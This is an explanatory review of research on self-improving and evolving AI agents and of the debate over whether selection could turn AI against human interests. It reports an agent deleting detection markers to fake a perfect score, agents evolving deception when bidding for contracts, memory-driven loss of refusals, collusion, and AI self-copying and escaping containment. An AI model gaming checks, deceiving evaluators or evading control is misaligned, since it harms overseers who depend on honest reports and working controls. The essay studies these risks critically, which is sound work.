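In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each branch of the family tree learns only from its own history. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) argue in *Group-Evolving Agents* that this wastes discoveries. Their system picks two parents at a time and shows each of them both parents' code changes, test logs and failures before it rewrites itself. To choose parents, the program ranks every agent $i$ by

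$$\text{score}(i)=\alpha_i\sqrt{\text{nov}(i)},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the agent's performance on coding tasks and $\text{nov}(i)$ measures how far its pattern of solved and unsolved tasks differs from those of the four most similar agents. The square root keeps novelty from outweighing performance.

Weng and colleagues' best agent reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0%, and 88.3% on Polyglot, up from 38.2%. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced the same number of agents reached 56.7% and 68.3%. The researchers traced nine important tool improvements through both SWE-bench runs. Their best agent had eight of them, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had five, because the other four had appeared in branches it did not descend from.

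These rises reflect both self-improvement and a change of language model. Weng and colleagues switched to a stronger coding model two thirds of the way through the SWE-bench run and halfway through the Polyglot run. They suggest that progress sped up in the middle and late rounds because the archive had become varied enough, but they introduced the new model at about the same time. The comparison between the two systems is fairer, since both switched models at the same stage. Weng and colleagues also tested the first and best agents on the same range of models, and the best agent did better with every model, so its code must account for some of the gain.

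The agents also grew. Eight rounds of changes on SWE-bench added 9,663 lines of code. This is growth in complexity if we measure complexity by counting parts, although some of the lines may be tests or duplicates. Both groups of researchers warn that repeated self-modification could make agents too complicated for people to understand.

### Are these systems open-ended?

Neither paper shows that its system meets the definition based on novelty and learnability, because neither measures how well an observer can predict later agents. Zhang and colleagues cite the definition but report benchmark scores, which measure task performance rather than predictability. Scores also cannot rise above 100%, and the newer system already has little room left to improve on Polyglot.

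The result of such a measurement would depend heavily on what the observer looked at. Suppose the observer records only which of 50 tasks each agent solves. There are $2^{50}$ possible patterns, so the observer must eventually run out of new ones. Sigaud and colleagues' definition requires an unlimited number of distinct products, so under that definition the process could never be open-ended for this observer. The novelty score that Weng and colleagues use has the same limit because it also compares patterns of solved tasks. An engineer who read the agents' code might keep finding new things for much longer.

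Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version might evolve its own tasks along with its agents, which would free it from a single objective "as in true open-ended processes". They also leave open whether a longer run would bring further gains. So far, these systems have improved on fixed tests for a few dozen rounds, which is a real achievement but weak evidence that they can keep inventing new things indefinitely.

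Several successors loosen the remaining restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive whole family lines are, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* calls two other systems "fully open-ended" because they can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. This is a looser use of the term, since a system free to edit everything about itself may still stall.

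### The wider loop inside AI laboratories

AI companies run a larger loop, in which staff use current models to help build the next ones. In this loop the model does change, and people can replace a test once it stops being useful. Safety researchers call such a loop recursive self-improvement and have long discussed where it could lead.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers wrote their own code until 2023, then began copying short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write entire files. Anthropic says that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company adopted. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make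 these ratings.

Such figures measure who does the work, not how fast it advances. If writing code is not what slows research down, a model could write all of it and progress would hardly accelerate. Measuring what AI agents add to a research problem that people are already working on would be more informative. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried this using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times faster, and METR's very uncertain estimate was that a further 1% took a person about 16 hours. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an entry from March 2026, and they made only small contributions. The task was hard partly because contestants had already found the easier improvements, but the same is true of much frontier research.

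Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether the loop of AI improving AI could keep accelerating by itself. Their answer depends on elasticities, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. In an invented example, 10% better AI raises research output by 5%, and 10% more research output makes AI 8% better. The elasticities are 0.5 and 0.8, so their product is 0.4. An initial improvement of 10% then leads to a further 4%, then 1.6%, and eventually a total of about 17%. AI speeds up its own development, but the effect dies away. If the product were above 1, each round would add more than the last.

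In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation from existing data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. Two of them explain in a note for METR (2026) that they care about the question because they want to forecast AI capabilities, and a period of rapid growth does not show whether growth is about to speed up. Their estimate counts against the claim that a runaway process has already begun. It is less reassuring about the next few years because the feedback is still changing.

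### Four routes to misevolution

The safety experiments use smaller loops, in which an agent changes part of itself over a limited number of rounds. Showing that self-modification made an agent less safe requires comparing it with the same agent before the change, because the original may have behaved just as badly.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for a loss of safety caused by an agent's own changes to itself. They looked for it in the model's weights and in the agent's memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it carries out the steps of a task). The table gives their main measurements and the effect of a simple repair, such as brief safety training or an added warning in the instructions.

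| Route | What the agent did | Measure | Before | After | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B trained on tasks it had invented | Safe responses | above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B saved strategies from past coding tasks | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools it wrote | Eight models created tools and reused them | Unsafe outcomes | no figure | 65.5% | untested |
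| Tools it found | Qwen3-235B examined public code with hidden malicious parts | Refusals to adopt it | no figure | 7.28% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | A search program rearranged the steps for Qwen2.5-72B | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The clearest evidence of drift comes from systems that change their own weights. Shao and colleagues tested models of several sizes that had trained on data they generated themselves, and all became less safe, even when that data contained nothing openly harmful. When the researchers ran 200 steps of self-training on two Qwen models and checked safety every ten steps, it declined gradually. Another agent, which operates a computer, refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before it trained itself, but afterwards it followed the instructions and clicked on the sites. A model with fixed weights cannot become less safe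 in this way. Further training by developers can also weaken a model's safety, but developers choose the training data and can add safety examples.

Memory produced the largest measured fall in refusals. The coding agent spent three rounds on ordinary SWE-bench problems and drew strategies from them. With these strategies in its prompt, it refused far fewer harmful requests, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent's own history clearly made the difference, but it was compared with an empty memory. A long, neutral text about programming might have had some of the same effect, and testing one would show how much depends on what the agent learned.

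Shao and colleagues also tested whether agents learn bad shortcuts from past success. They wrote 40 cases in which an agent had memories of customers or patients rewarding a certain response, then received a new request for which that response was wrong. In one, a medical agent told a person who had been shot to try deep breathing. Seven leading models chose the harmful shortcut in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the memories. But the researchers wrote the memories themselves, so this result shows only that misleading memories can lead a model to make harmful choices. In a smaller simulation, memories built up naturally over 100 customer-service conversations. The agent behaved steadily until about the sixtieth, then abruptly became unsafe. It had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings.

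In the workflow experiment, the search program settled on a procedure that looked harmless, in which the model writes three answers and picks one. When the request was harmful, the model tended to pick the most detailed answer, which was often the most dangerous. The effect is real, but an engineer could have built the same procedure by hand with the same result. The search made the change without anyone checking how it affected safety. Even before the change, the agent refused barely a third of harmful requests.

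The tool experiments do not show drift, because they have no earlier measurement for comparison and a fixed agent would fail in the same ways. A model that writes insecure code, or misses malicious code in a public project, has that weakness before it changes anything. Self-modification matters here because an agent that saves a faulty tool will use it again, perhaps where the fault does more damage.

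### When experience outweighs training

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) make the broader claim in *Alignment Tipping Process* that an agent can start out aligned and then "tip" into bad behaviour as its experience shows that breaking the rules is rewarded. In their experiments, the program adds a record of past decisions and rewards to the prompt before each new round, while the weights and instructions stay the same.

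In the first experiment, agents solved mathematics problems either by reasoning alone, which cost 0.2 units, or with a coding tool, which cost 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth the extra 0.5 units if it raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or about 42 on an easy one. Han and colleagues gave the agents up to five rounds of easy problems, then hard ones.

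Most agents had come to use the tool less often. One version of the small model Qwen3-4B had received extra training to use it. This version used the tool on 57.3% of hard problems at the start and 17.2% after five rounds, while its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The version without this training ended up slightly more accurate, at 50.3%. GPT-4.1-mini's tool use fell less, from 58.6% to 47.1%. Skipping the tool was sensible on the easy problems, so the agents were failing to recognise that circumstances had changed, which is very different from turning against their users.

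The second experiment put eight copies of Qwen3-8B in a game where each could collude. If enough did, every colluder's capital grew by 20%; if too few did, the colluders lost 20%, and those who stayed out kept what they had. When success required four colluders, safety training cut the initial rate of collusion from 76.8% to as little as 35.7%, but the rate climbed again over three rounds as agents saw collusion succeed. When success required six or eight, early failures discouraged collusion, which often fell almost to zero. Experience can therefore make agents more or less likely to collude, depending on what the environment rewards.

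A third experiment weakens the claim that alignment training offers little protection. Two groups of agents bargained over a number that one group was supposed to raise and the other to lower. Over six rounds, untrained agents increasingly abandoned their side, while agents trained to keep to their roles did so in every round.

All of this happens through the prompt, so a fixed model would behave the same way if its operator kept a transcript. Whether that is called self-modification depends on whether a growing record counts as a change to the agent, but the label matters little for safety testing. Most products with a lasting memory work this way, and a test that starts from an empty record will miss the effect.

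### Agents that bid for contracts

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolving Deception* that agents competing for contracts "evolve" dishonesty. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents bid for a client's job, and each has a private profile of its true abilities, costs and limits. The model GPT-4o plays the client and sees only what the bidders say. A second copy sees everything and counts the false claims. After a session, the agent reflects on what happened and rewrites its own instructions.

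Six models took part, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. When the instructions did not mention deception, the share of sessions with at least one falsehood rose from 84–94%, depending on the model, to 90–98%. The agents were thus lying in the great majority of sessions before any rewriting, and a fixed agent would have done so too. But rewriting made the lying more pervasive and far more effective. For GPT-5, the share of statements containing a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%, and its success rate rose from 6% to 48%.

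The title's claim that "deception wins" goes further than this. Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in game theory is one that rare alternatives cannot displace once a population has adopted it. Their main experiment allowed each agent only one rewrite and had no population in which strategies could spread. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) likewise classes this experiment as individual self-change rather than selection among many agents.

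The comparison with honesty-guided agents is also unclear. Some agents received guidance to become more truthful, and Gemini then won every contract. But by the paper's measure, the honesty-guided versions of Gemini and Kimi made more distinct false claims per session than agents without guidance, about 5.3 compared with 3.7. Ying and colleagues interpret this as the extra rhetoric that honest agents need to compete, although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. Either the guidance failed or the measure is unreliable. The experiment does show that an agent that rewrites its instructions to win may become better at deceiving, even after a single rewrite.

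### Gaming the test

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a case that depends more directly on self-modification. Its creators found no harmful behaviour in the main runs, which took place in isolated environments with time limits. In a separate run, they gave the system a different goal: to stop its agents from making up the results of tools they had not used, as language models sometimes do. To detect this, the researchers had the software add markers to its records whenever an agent used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool.

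One agent earned a perfect score after only two modifications. Against instructions, it had removed the markers in its code that the detector looked for, without fixing the underlying problem. Another agent scored slightly lower but had made real progress. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they report that this kind of gaming was more common when the code was visible. A fixed agent could not have cheated this way, because doing so required editing code that its evaluation relied on. The record of every modification let the researchers find out what had happened, which is an argument for keeping such records.

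Lo and Zhao (2026) show in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* why more self-improvement need not correct a mistake like this. In their model, a lineage of agents repeatedly faces two possible actions. The first succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise the second does, and only agents that chose correctly reproduce. The lineage grows fastest if the share $f$ that choose the first action equals $p$. Any other share costs it

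$$\mathcal{R}_p(f)=p\log\frac{p}{f}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

in expected growth per generation, on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose $p$ is really 0.7, but the agents evaluate themselves as if it were 0.5. A lineage that starts at $f=0.9$ has a true loss of 0.154. As $f$ moves towards 0.5, the lineage's own evaluation keeps improving, but its true loss falls to zero at 0.7 and then rises to 0.082, where it stays. If the agents generate and test more variants of themselves, they only reach the wrong answer sooner. Lo and Zhao find that natural selection can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly, because it acts on real outcomes rather than the agents' evaluations.

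## Would natural selection turn AI systems against human interests?

Natural selection favours whatever spreads, and what helps an AI system spread may be bad for people. Some researchers expect competition to favour AI systems that work against human interests, even if no developer wants them. Others reply that people choose which AI systems to copy, much as breeders choose which dogs to mate, and will mostly choose obedient systems.

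### Competition and selfish traits

The best-known version of the argument, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), has two premises. The first is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. The second is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures developers would otherwise apply. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

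A selfish trait, in this sense, helps an agent spread its own information, often at the expense of others. The agent doesn't need a motive. A lion that kills another male's cubs can mate sooner with their mother, so genes for killing cubs spread even though the lion knows nothing about genes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, describes selfish traits in AI as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. These definitions are very broad. Hendrycks says that an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, and by that standard a tractor might be selfish too. Evidence that AI is becoming selfish in this sense would not show that it will deceive its owners or resist being shut down.

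Hendrycks argues that AI meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Companies adapt agents to different jobs, which creates variation. New agents resemble old ones because developers copy code, imitate successful rivals, and reuse designs and data that worked before, even when they train a model from scratch. Customers adopt some agents and drop others, so some spread further. Hendrycks also imagines AIs changing their own code thousands of times an hour, so that millions of generations could pass within a human lifetime.

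He then considers which traits would help an agent to spread. Being useful would help, but so would merely seeming useful. If a company has two agents, one easy to switch off and one so entangled in daily operations that removing it would cause chaos, the company is more likely to keep the second. Being hard to remove is therefore an advantage, even for an agent with no wish to survive. Likewise, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, and will sometimes do better.

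Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself to play, which made its decisions much harder to explain. Language models then acquired abilities that their makers had not expected. This history suggests that developers will give up transparency for performance, but it does not show that AI systems have become more selfish.

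Organisms also help one another, mainly when they are related or can expect something in return. Hendrycks doubts that either condition will hold between humans and AI systems that surpass them at everything. But he allows that unprecedented global coordination could suppress the competition that drives selection.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a more conditional case in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the journal *PNAS*. They discuss AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve, and distinguish two ways this might happen. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for selection and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and whatever copies itself most successfully spreads. Tierra worked like a small,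 contained version of the ecosystem scenario.

Evolvable AI could also adapt much faster than organisms do. An AI agent can pass on whatever it has learned, whereas a mouse that learns its way through a maze cannot pass the route on to its young. The AI also would not have to wait for a lucky mutation. Bacteria sometimes acquire working genes from other bacteria, and Rob Brooks explains in an article for Stuff that a language model might do something similar. According to the *PNAS* paper, it could predict which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find existing code that provides them.

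Attempts at containment may make matters worse, because they select for whatever escapes them, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a program doubles in number every day, and after each doubling defenders delete 90% of the ordinary copies but only 40% of a rare variant. The ordinary copies fall to a fifth of their number each day, while the variant grows by 20%. If the outbreak starts with a million ordinary copies and ten of the variant, after ten days the ordinary copies are gone and about 62 of the variant remain.

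The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of the institutes involved, says in its press release *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that human control over reproduction must therefore be "absolute and complete". The arithmetic supports a slightly weaker requirement, since the variant would also die out if defenders deleted 60% of it each day. Similarly, vaccination eradicated smallpox without reaching everyone. Containment can be imperfect as long as no variant replaces its losses, but defenders cannot test it against variants that do not exist yet.

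Müller and his co-authors also think that evolvable AI could become dangerous well before it matched human intelligence. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it manipulates the behaviour of mammals. *Robot Evolution*, a 2021 paper, made a similar point about physical robots, which might do serious harm with only the intelligence of an animal, especially if they worked together like ants or wasps. On this view, human-level AI is an arbitrary threshold, and a more important one may be the point at which AI is complex enough to evolve towards greater complexity.

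The rabies example shows that harm does not require intelligence. It gives less support to the press release's claim that an efficient self-replicating system would "sooner or later" divert resources that people need to live. That outcome depends on whether the system can keep growing while people try to stop it, and a simple replicator might be easy to remove.

### The case for domestication

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but argue that this isn't enough to make AI selfish, because dog breeding also satisfies them and has produced many meek, obedient dogs. They think Hendrycks starts from this minimal definition of natural selection and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which no intelligent agent does the choosing. Hendrycks had set aside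 the distinction between blind and deliberate selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology.

Boudry and Friederich borrow from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith the idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. AI development differs from a typical Darwinian process in several ways. Its family trees are tangled because companies take ideas from one another, and engineers often make large, deliberate changes, whereas biological mutation makes small, random ones. Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to the fact that people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw. As long as people do so, AI is "domesticated", Boudry and Friederich's term for the breeder scenario. They stress that domestication does not make AI safe, since an army could breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible.

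They also don't think that market pressure necessarily makes products more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed fiercely, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has many more uses and its designers often cannot explain how it works. They think this makes AI harder to keep safe but gives no reason to expect it to become selfish.

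The comparison with airlines works only if buyers notice failures and suffer from them. A plane crash makes the news, and its victims include the airline's own customers. When an AI sales agent misleads people on behalf of its owner, the owner may profit and the victims may never find out. Competition favours products that benefit their buyers, so it could favour the dangerous agent as it favoured the safer aeroplane.

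Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one scenario. If highly intelligent AI systems "went feral", meaning they reproduced and competed without human supervision, many generations of selection could well produce agents that seek dominance and resist being switched off.

### The exchange of 2026

In their *PNAS* paper, Müller and colleagues criticised this account for assuming that someone has central control. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights are public, and users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions survive. To Müller and colleagues, this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if a developer selects for docility, a platform may later select for engagement, or a criminal for the ability to evade filters.

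Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that selection by many people is still breeding, just as thousands of farmers shaped medieval crops without any central plan. He adds that AI is less likely to converge on a single selfish type because different people want different things. If someone breeds an addictive AI for profit, the harm comes from a human intention, as it does with cigarettes.

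The two sides mostly agree about what would happen here but disagree about whether to call it natural selection. A better question is whether the many people choosing AI systems have anything in common. Farmers who prefer different crops all replant whatever survived the winter. Similarly, people who want different things from AI may all tend to keep the systems that are hardest to replace. A trait that nobody wants can then spread widely, even while humans make every decision.

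Another disagreement is over whether selecting AI for intelligence makes it harder to control. Müller and colleagues argue that farmers bred animals for traits such as fur colour or milk, which did not affect how well farmers could control them, whereas developers breed AI for cognitive ability, the trait that gives humans control. Boudry points out that chess computers have outplayed grandmasters for years without becoming any harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

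Chess programs can only choose chess moves, so they are a poor guide to agents that write software and operate other computers. But Boudry is right to separate ability from inclination. Greater ability would make escape easier for an agent that had a reason to escape, but it would not by itself give the agent a reason. Whether breeding agents for ability also changes their inclinations is an empirical question.

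In July 2026 *PNAS* printed a letter from Boudry together with a response, *Reply to Boudry*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). They add that developers can judge complex AI only by its "phenotype", or outward behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that this is probably true and carries some risk, but notes that dog breeders also worked this way for millennia. Breeding by outward traits did go wrong at times. Boudry and Friederich mention potatoes that became poisonous when a dormant gene reactivated.

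Rare faults are more serious in AI because millions of people may use copies of the same model. Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in a million tasks. A trial of 10,000 tasks would have about a 1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas a billion tasks in ordinary use would trigger it about a thousand times. This is a good reason to worry that testing will miss rare faults, but it applies equally to a model that nobody bred and has no selfish traits.

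### Can deception evolve under human control?

The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that AI systems already show "deceptive competence" after ordinary safety training, which makes it harder for people to select the safe ones. Boudry thinks these systems are mostly imitating human writing. If someone puts a language model in a story about a rogue AI, it continues the story. In nature, deception helps the deceiver leave more copies, but he sees no such benefit for a model already in use. Companies that discover deception usually train the model to stop, so selection, if anything, works against deception. Müller and colleagues respond that deception gives an AI leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training.

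Boudry and Friederich had also objected that an AI must have selfish aims before it can hide them to survive selection, so its deception cannot explain where those aims came from.

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) models AI systems that design their successors while humans decide how much computing power each lineage receives. If being useful and fooling evaluators contribute additively to the resources a system receives, selection increases both. This happens even if the system has no aims of its own and humans keep control over resources.

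Suppose an honest design is worth 8 units to its users and receives 8 units of computing power. A rival is worth only 7, but it misleads its evaluators into crediting it with 3 more, so it receives 10. If copies are exact and their number is proportional to computing power, the ratio of rival copies to honest ones grows by 25% per generation and is more than nine times its starting value after ten generations.

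Harris's result weakens the claim that deception must begin with selfish aims. It does not show that deceiving evaluators benefits a model in practice. That depends on how often the evaluators catch it. Retraining every model they catch may not be enough, because models that deceive undetected keep their advantage. Harris suggests allocating resources by performance on objective tasks instead of by human judgement. That would help only if the tasks are hard to cheat on, and one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents cheated an automatic check.

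### What would happen after an escape, and how close is it?

Boudry considers it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because someone releases them deliberately. He expects an arms race rather than the end of the world. He compares the situation most closely to computer viruses, which defenders have fought for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. He also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

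These comparisons are less reassuring than they seem. In their joint paper, Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as a marginal case of evolution because their copies do not vary. Human programmers usually create the new strains, so the history of computer viruses mainly shows how well defenders cope with human attackers. Parasites depend on living hosts, but an AI system that competed with people for electricity or computing power might not need them alive. Boudry acknowledges that humans wiped out several species of large animals, but he expects feral AI to face well-behaved AI systems that are much better opponents than those animals were. Those systems could be an effective defence, provided they are trustworthy.

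Müller and colleagues argue that some current techniques, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, are moving closer to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry correctly answers that people set that system's benchmarks and that none of its agents reproduce in the wild. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues cite researchers' reports that current AI systems can copy themselves without explicit instructions, in some cases by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They accept that this ability did not evolve, but say it could allow an ecosystem scenario to begin.

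Müller and colleagues asked in their *PNAS* paper whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", a reference to the city where the COVID-19 pandemic began. Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, whereas AI has always been domesticated. They replied that they had meant that people knew the routes to such a pandemic beforehand and could have regulated them.

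The length of that history matters less if agents can add working code to themselves. Boudry and Friederich emphasise that changes to AI are often large and deliberate, which makes its development less Darwinian. But such changes may also produce a dangerous ability in far fewer generations than random mutation would need. Biology gives mixed evidence about how a domesticated lineage would fare after escaping. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that domestication can leave organisms poorly equipped for the wild, yet many have established themselves there.

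One problem is that neither side says what would count as getting closer. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose looking for five properties: the system can create new instances by itself, its changes persist and pass to later versions, something generates variation, something selects among the variants, and the system can act on the outside world, for example through a web browser or cloud computers.

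The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly has inheritance, variation and selection, but a fixed program controls when its agents produce offspring, and the agents work in isolation. A commercial agent may have much wider access to the world without passing anything on to successors. None of the examples in the exchange combines all five properties outside a controlled setting, which supports Boudry's view of the present. The lack of such an example is less reassuring about the next few years, because different systems already have different subsets of the properties.

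### Substrate-needs convergence

Remmelt Ellen, drawing on work by Forrest Landry, makes a stronger claim than Hendrycks or Müller and colleagues. Ellen argues that any AI able to maintain and reproduce itself would eventually make the world unliveable for humans, whatever its original goals. The argument is called "substrate-needs convergence", where the substrate is the physical material a system is made of.

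The argument starts from the different conditions that machines and human bodies need. Computers don't need breathable air or clean drinking water, and making them involves extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals. A self-sufficient population of machines would have countless parts that wear out, get replaced and vary slightly. Variations that happened to make the surroundings better for machines would tend to persist. On this argument, the environment would shift over a long enough period towards what machines need, and better alignment could not prevent this because no control system could predict and correct all the side effects of its own parts.

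One weakness is that selection needs differences that later copies inherit, and digital systems can remove many of these. A computer can compare a copy of a program with the original and discard the copy if it differs. Hardware is harder to check this way, but a factory can still inspect its products. Boudry and Friederich also question AI evolution in general, asking why a superintelligent AI would leave its future to blind selection when it could plan its own development.

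Defenders of the argument would reply that such planning requires foresight that no system can have. But control can be imperfect as long as it removes harmful variants faster than they spread, as in the example of the program that doubled every day. Selection may also fail to make systems ever better at spreading. In Harris's model, fitness can even decline towards zero. It reaches the highest attainable level only under extra assumptions, including that every system has some chance of starting a line of descendants like itself.

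The argument also gives no timescale for the change. A shift over a century would call for a very different response from one over ten million years. So the argument identifies a pressure that long-lived, self-sufficient machines might face, but it does not show that this pressure must outweigh any opposing ones.

### Selecting one trait and changing another

Boudry gives two possible sources of a desire for dominance, programming and long blind selection, but leaves out a third. The desire could arise as what biologists call a correlated trait, which changes because it is tied to another trait under selection.

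The Price equation, which describes how any average trait changes from one generation to the next, shows how this works. Let $z$ be the value of the trait in an individual, $\bar z$ the average in the population, $f$ the number of copies that an individual leaves, and $\bar f$ the average number of copies. Then

$$\Delta\bar z=\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},z\right)+\mathbb{E}_{\text{sel}}[z'-z],$$

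where $z'$ is the average value among an individual's copies, and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{sel}}$ is an average that gives more weight to parents with more copies. The first term is the effect of selection. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second is the effect of copying itself. If copies of a text tend to be longer than the original, for example, the average length will rise even without selection.

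Suppose that copying introduces no such bias and that reproductive success depends on the traits in a simple linear way. For several traits at once, the equation then becomes

$$\Delta z=G\beta.$$

Here $\Delta z$ lists the change in each trait's average, and $\beta$ lists how strongly each trait affects success when the others stay the same. $G$ is a table of the heritable variance of each trait in the population and the heritable covariance of each pair. The covariance is positive if the two traits tend to be high in the same individuals.

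As an invented example, take a company that breeds sales agents and scores them for persuasiveness and exaggeration. Each trait has a variance of 100, and their covariance is 60. The company copies agents only for their persuasiveness, with each extra point bringing 2% more copies. The change in one generation is

$$\begin{pmatrix}\Delta z_1\\ \Delta z_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}100&60\\60&100\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.02\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

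Persuasiveness rises by 2 points and exaggeration by 1.2, although the company never rewarded exaggeration. If the company also gave agents 1.2% fewer copies for each point of exaggeration, exaggeration would stay level and persuasiveness would rise by only 1.28 points. A breeder can therefore hold a trait steady by accepting slower progress, but has to be able to measure the trait.

### An experiment with a simulated market

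In October 2026, Charlie Pilgrim and colleagues published *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, which reports a direct test of this effect. They ran populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds each. All the agents used the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions. In every round, each agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936).

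In the two market conditions, agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined them 500 for each wrong answer, so they had to be right 80% of the time to break even. The other charged them 1 unit for each token, or fragment of text, they wrote and did not fine mistakes, so they could write no more than 100 tokens per answer without losing money. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with one whose instructions were a reworded version of those used by one of the five most profitable survivors.

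Nobody told the agents the payment rules or how well they had done, and the model that reworded the instructions did not know either. In a neutral group, the program removed two agents at random each round and copied the instructions of others, also at random. The researchers ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round | Founders with surviving descendants |
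|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

Charging for tokens cut their use by almost half, and accuracy fell sharply. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82, because the model does arithmetic better when it writes out its working. Instructions that suppressed the working therefore saved money but produced wrong answers. One surviving prompt read, "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every agent at the end descended from a single founder.

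The neutral group's accuracy also rose, from 38% to 67%. This increase is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.039), but not after correction for the study's 12 tests (p = 0.117). The rewording may still have tended to make instructions more elaborate, which would be the copying effect in the Price equation. If so, it could account for about half of the improvement in the market with fines, though the neutral group had more opportunity to drift because it had more replacements per round (2 against an average of 0.74). In the market with token charges, any such bias worked against the result, so selection is a convincing explanation there.

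The researchers used only one model and one kind of problem, and they chose two traits they already knew were correlated. Their agents did not trade or communicate. People also designed the market, including the rule that agents were paid even for wrong answers, and a customer who checked the answers would soon have stopped paying. Pilgrim and colleagues say that the outcome resembles selfish behaviour as Hendrycks describes it, but being cheap and bad at arithmetic is very different from seeking power.

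The experiment bears mainly on how much safety human-designed selection provides. In this breeder scenario, a trait that nobody meant to change deteriorated within 25 rounds, which counts against the assumption that breeding AI for one desirable trait will leave its other traits unchanged. The experiment does not test the claim that breeding for cognitive ability makes AI harder to control. To test that, researchers would have to select agents for ability and measure whether they also became more likely to evade oversight. The experiment also has no bearing on whether or how soon AI could escape human control.

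### Cooperation and audience approval

An earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) suggests that whether competition tends to make agents selfish depends on the model. According to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, agents played a game over ten generations in which they could give to one another. The more successful half of each generation survived, and new agents formed their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o.

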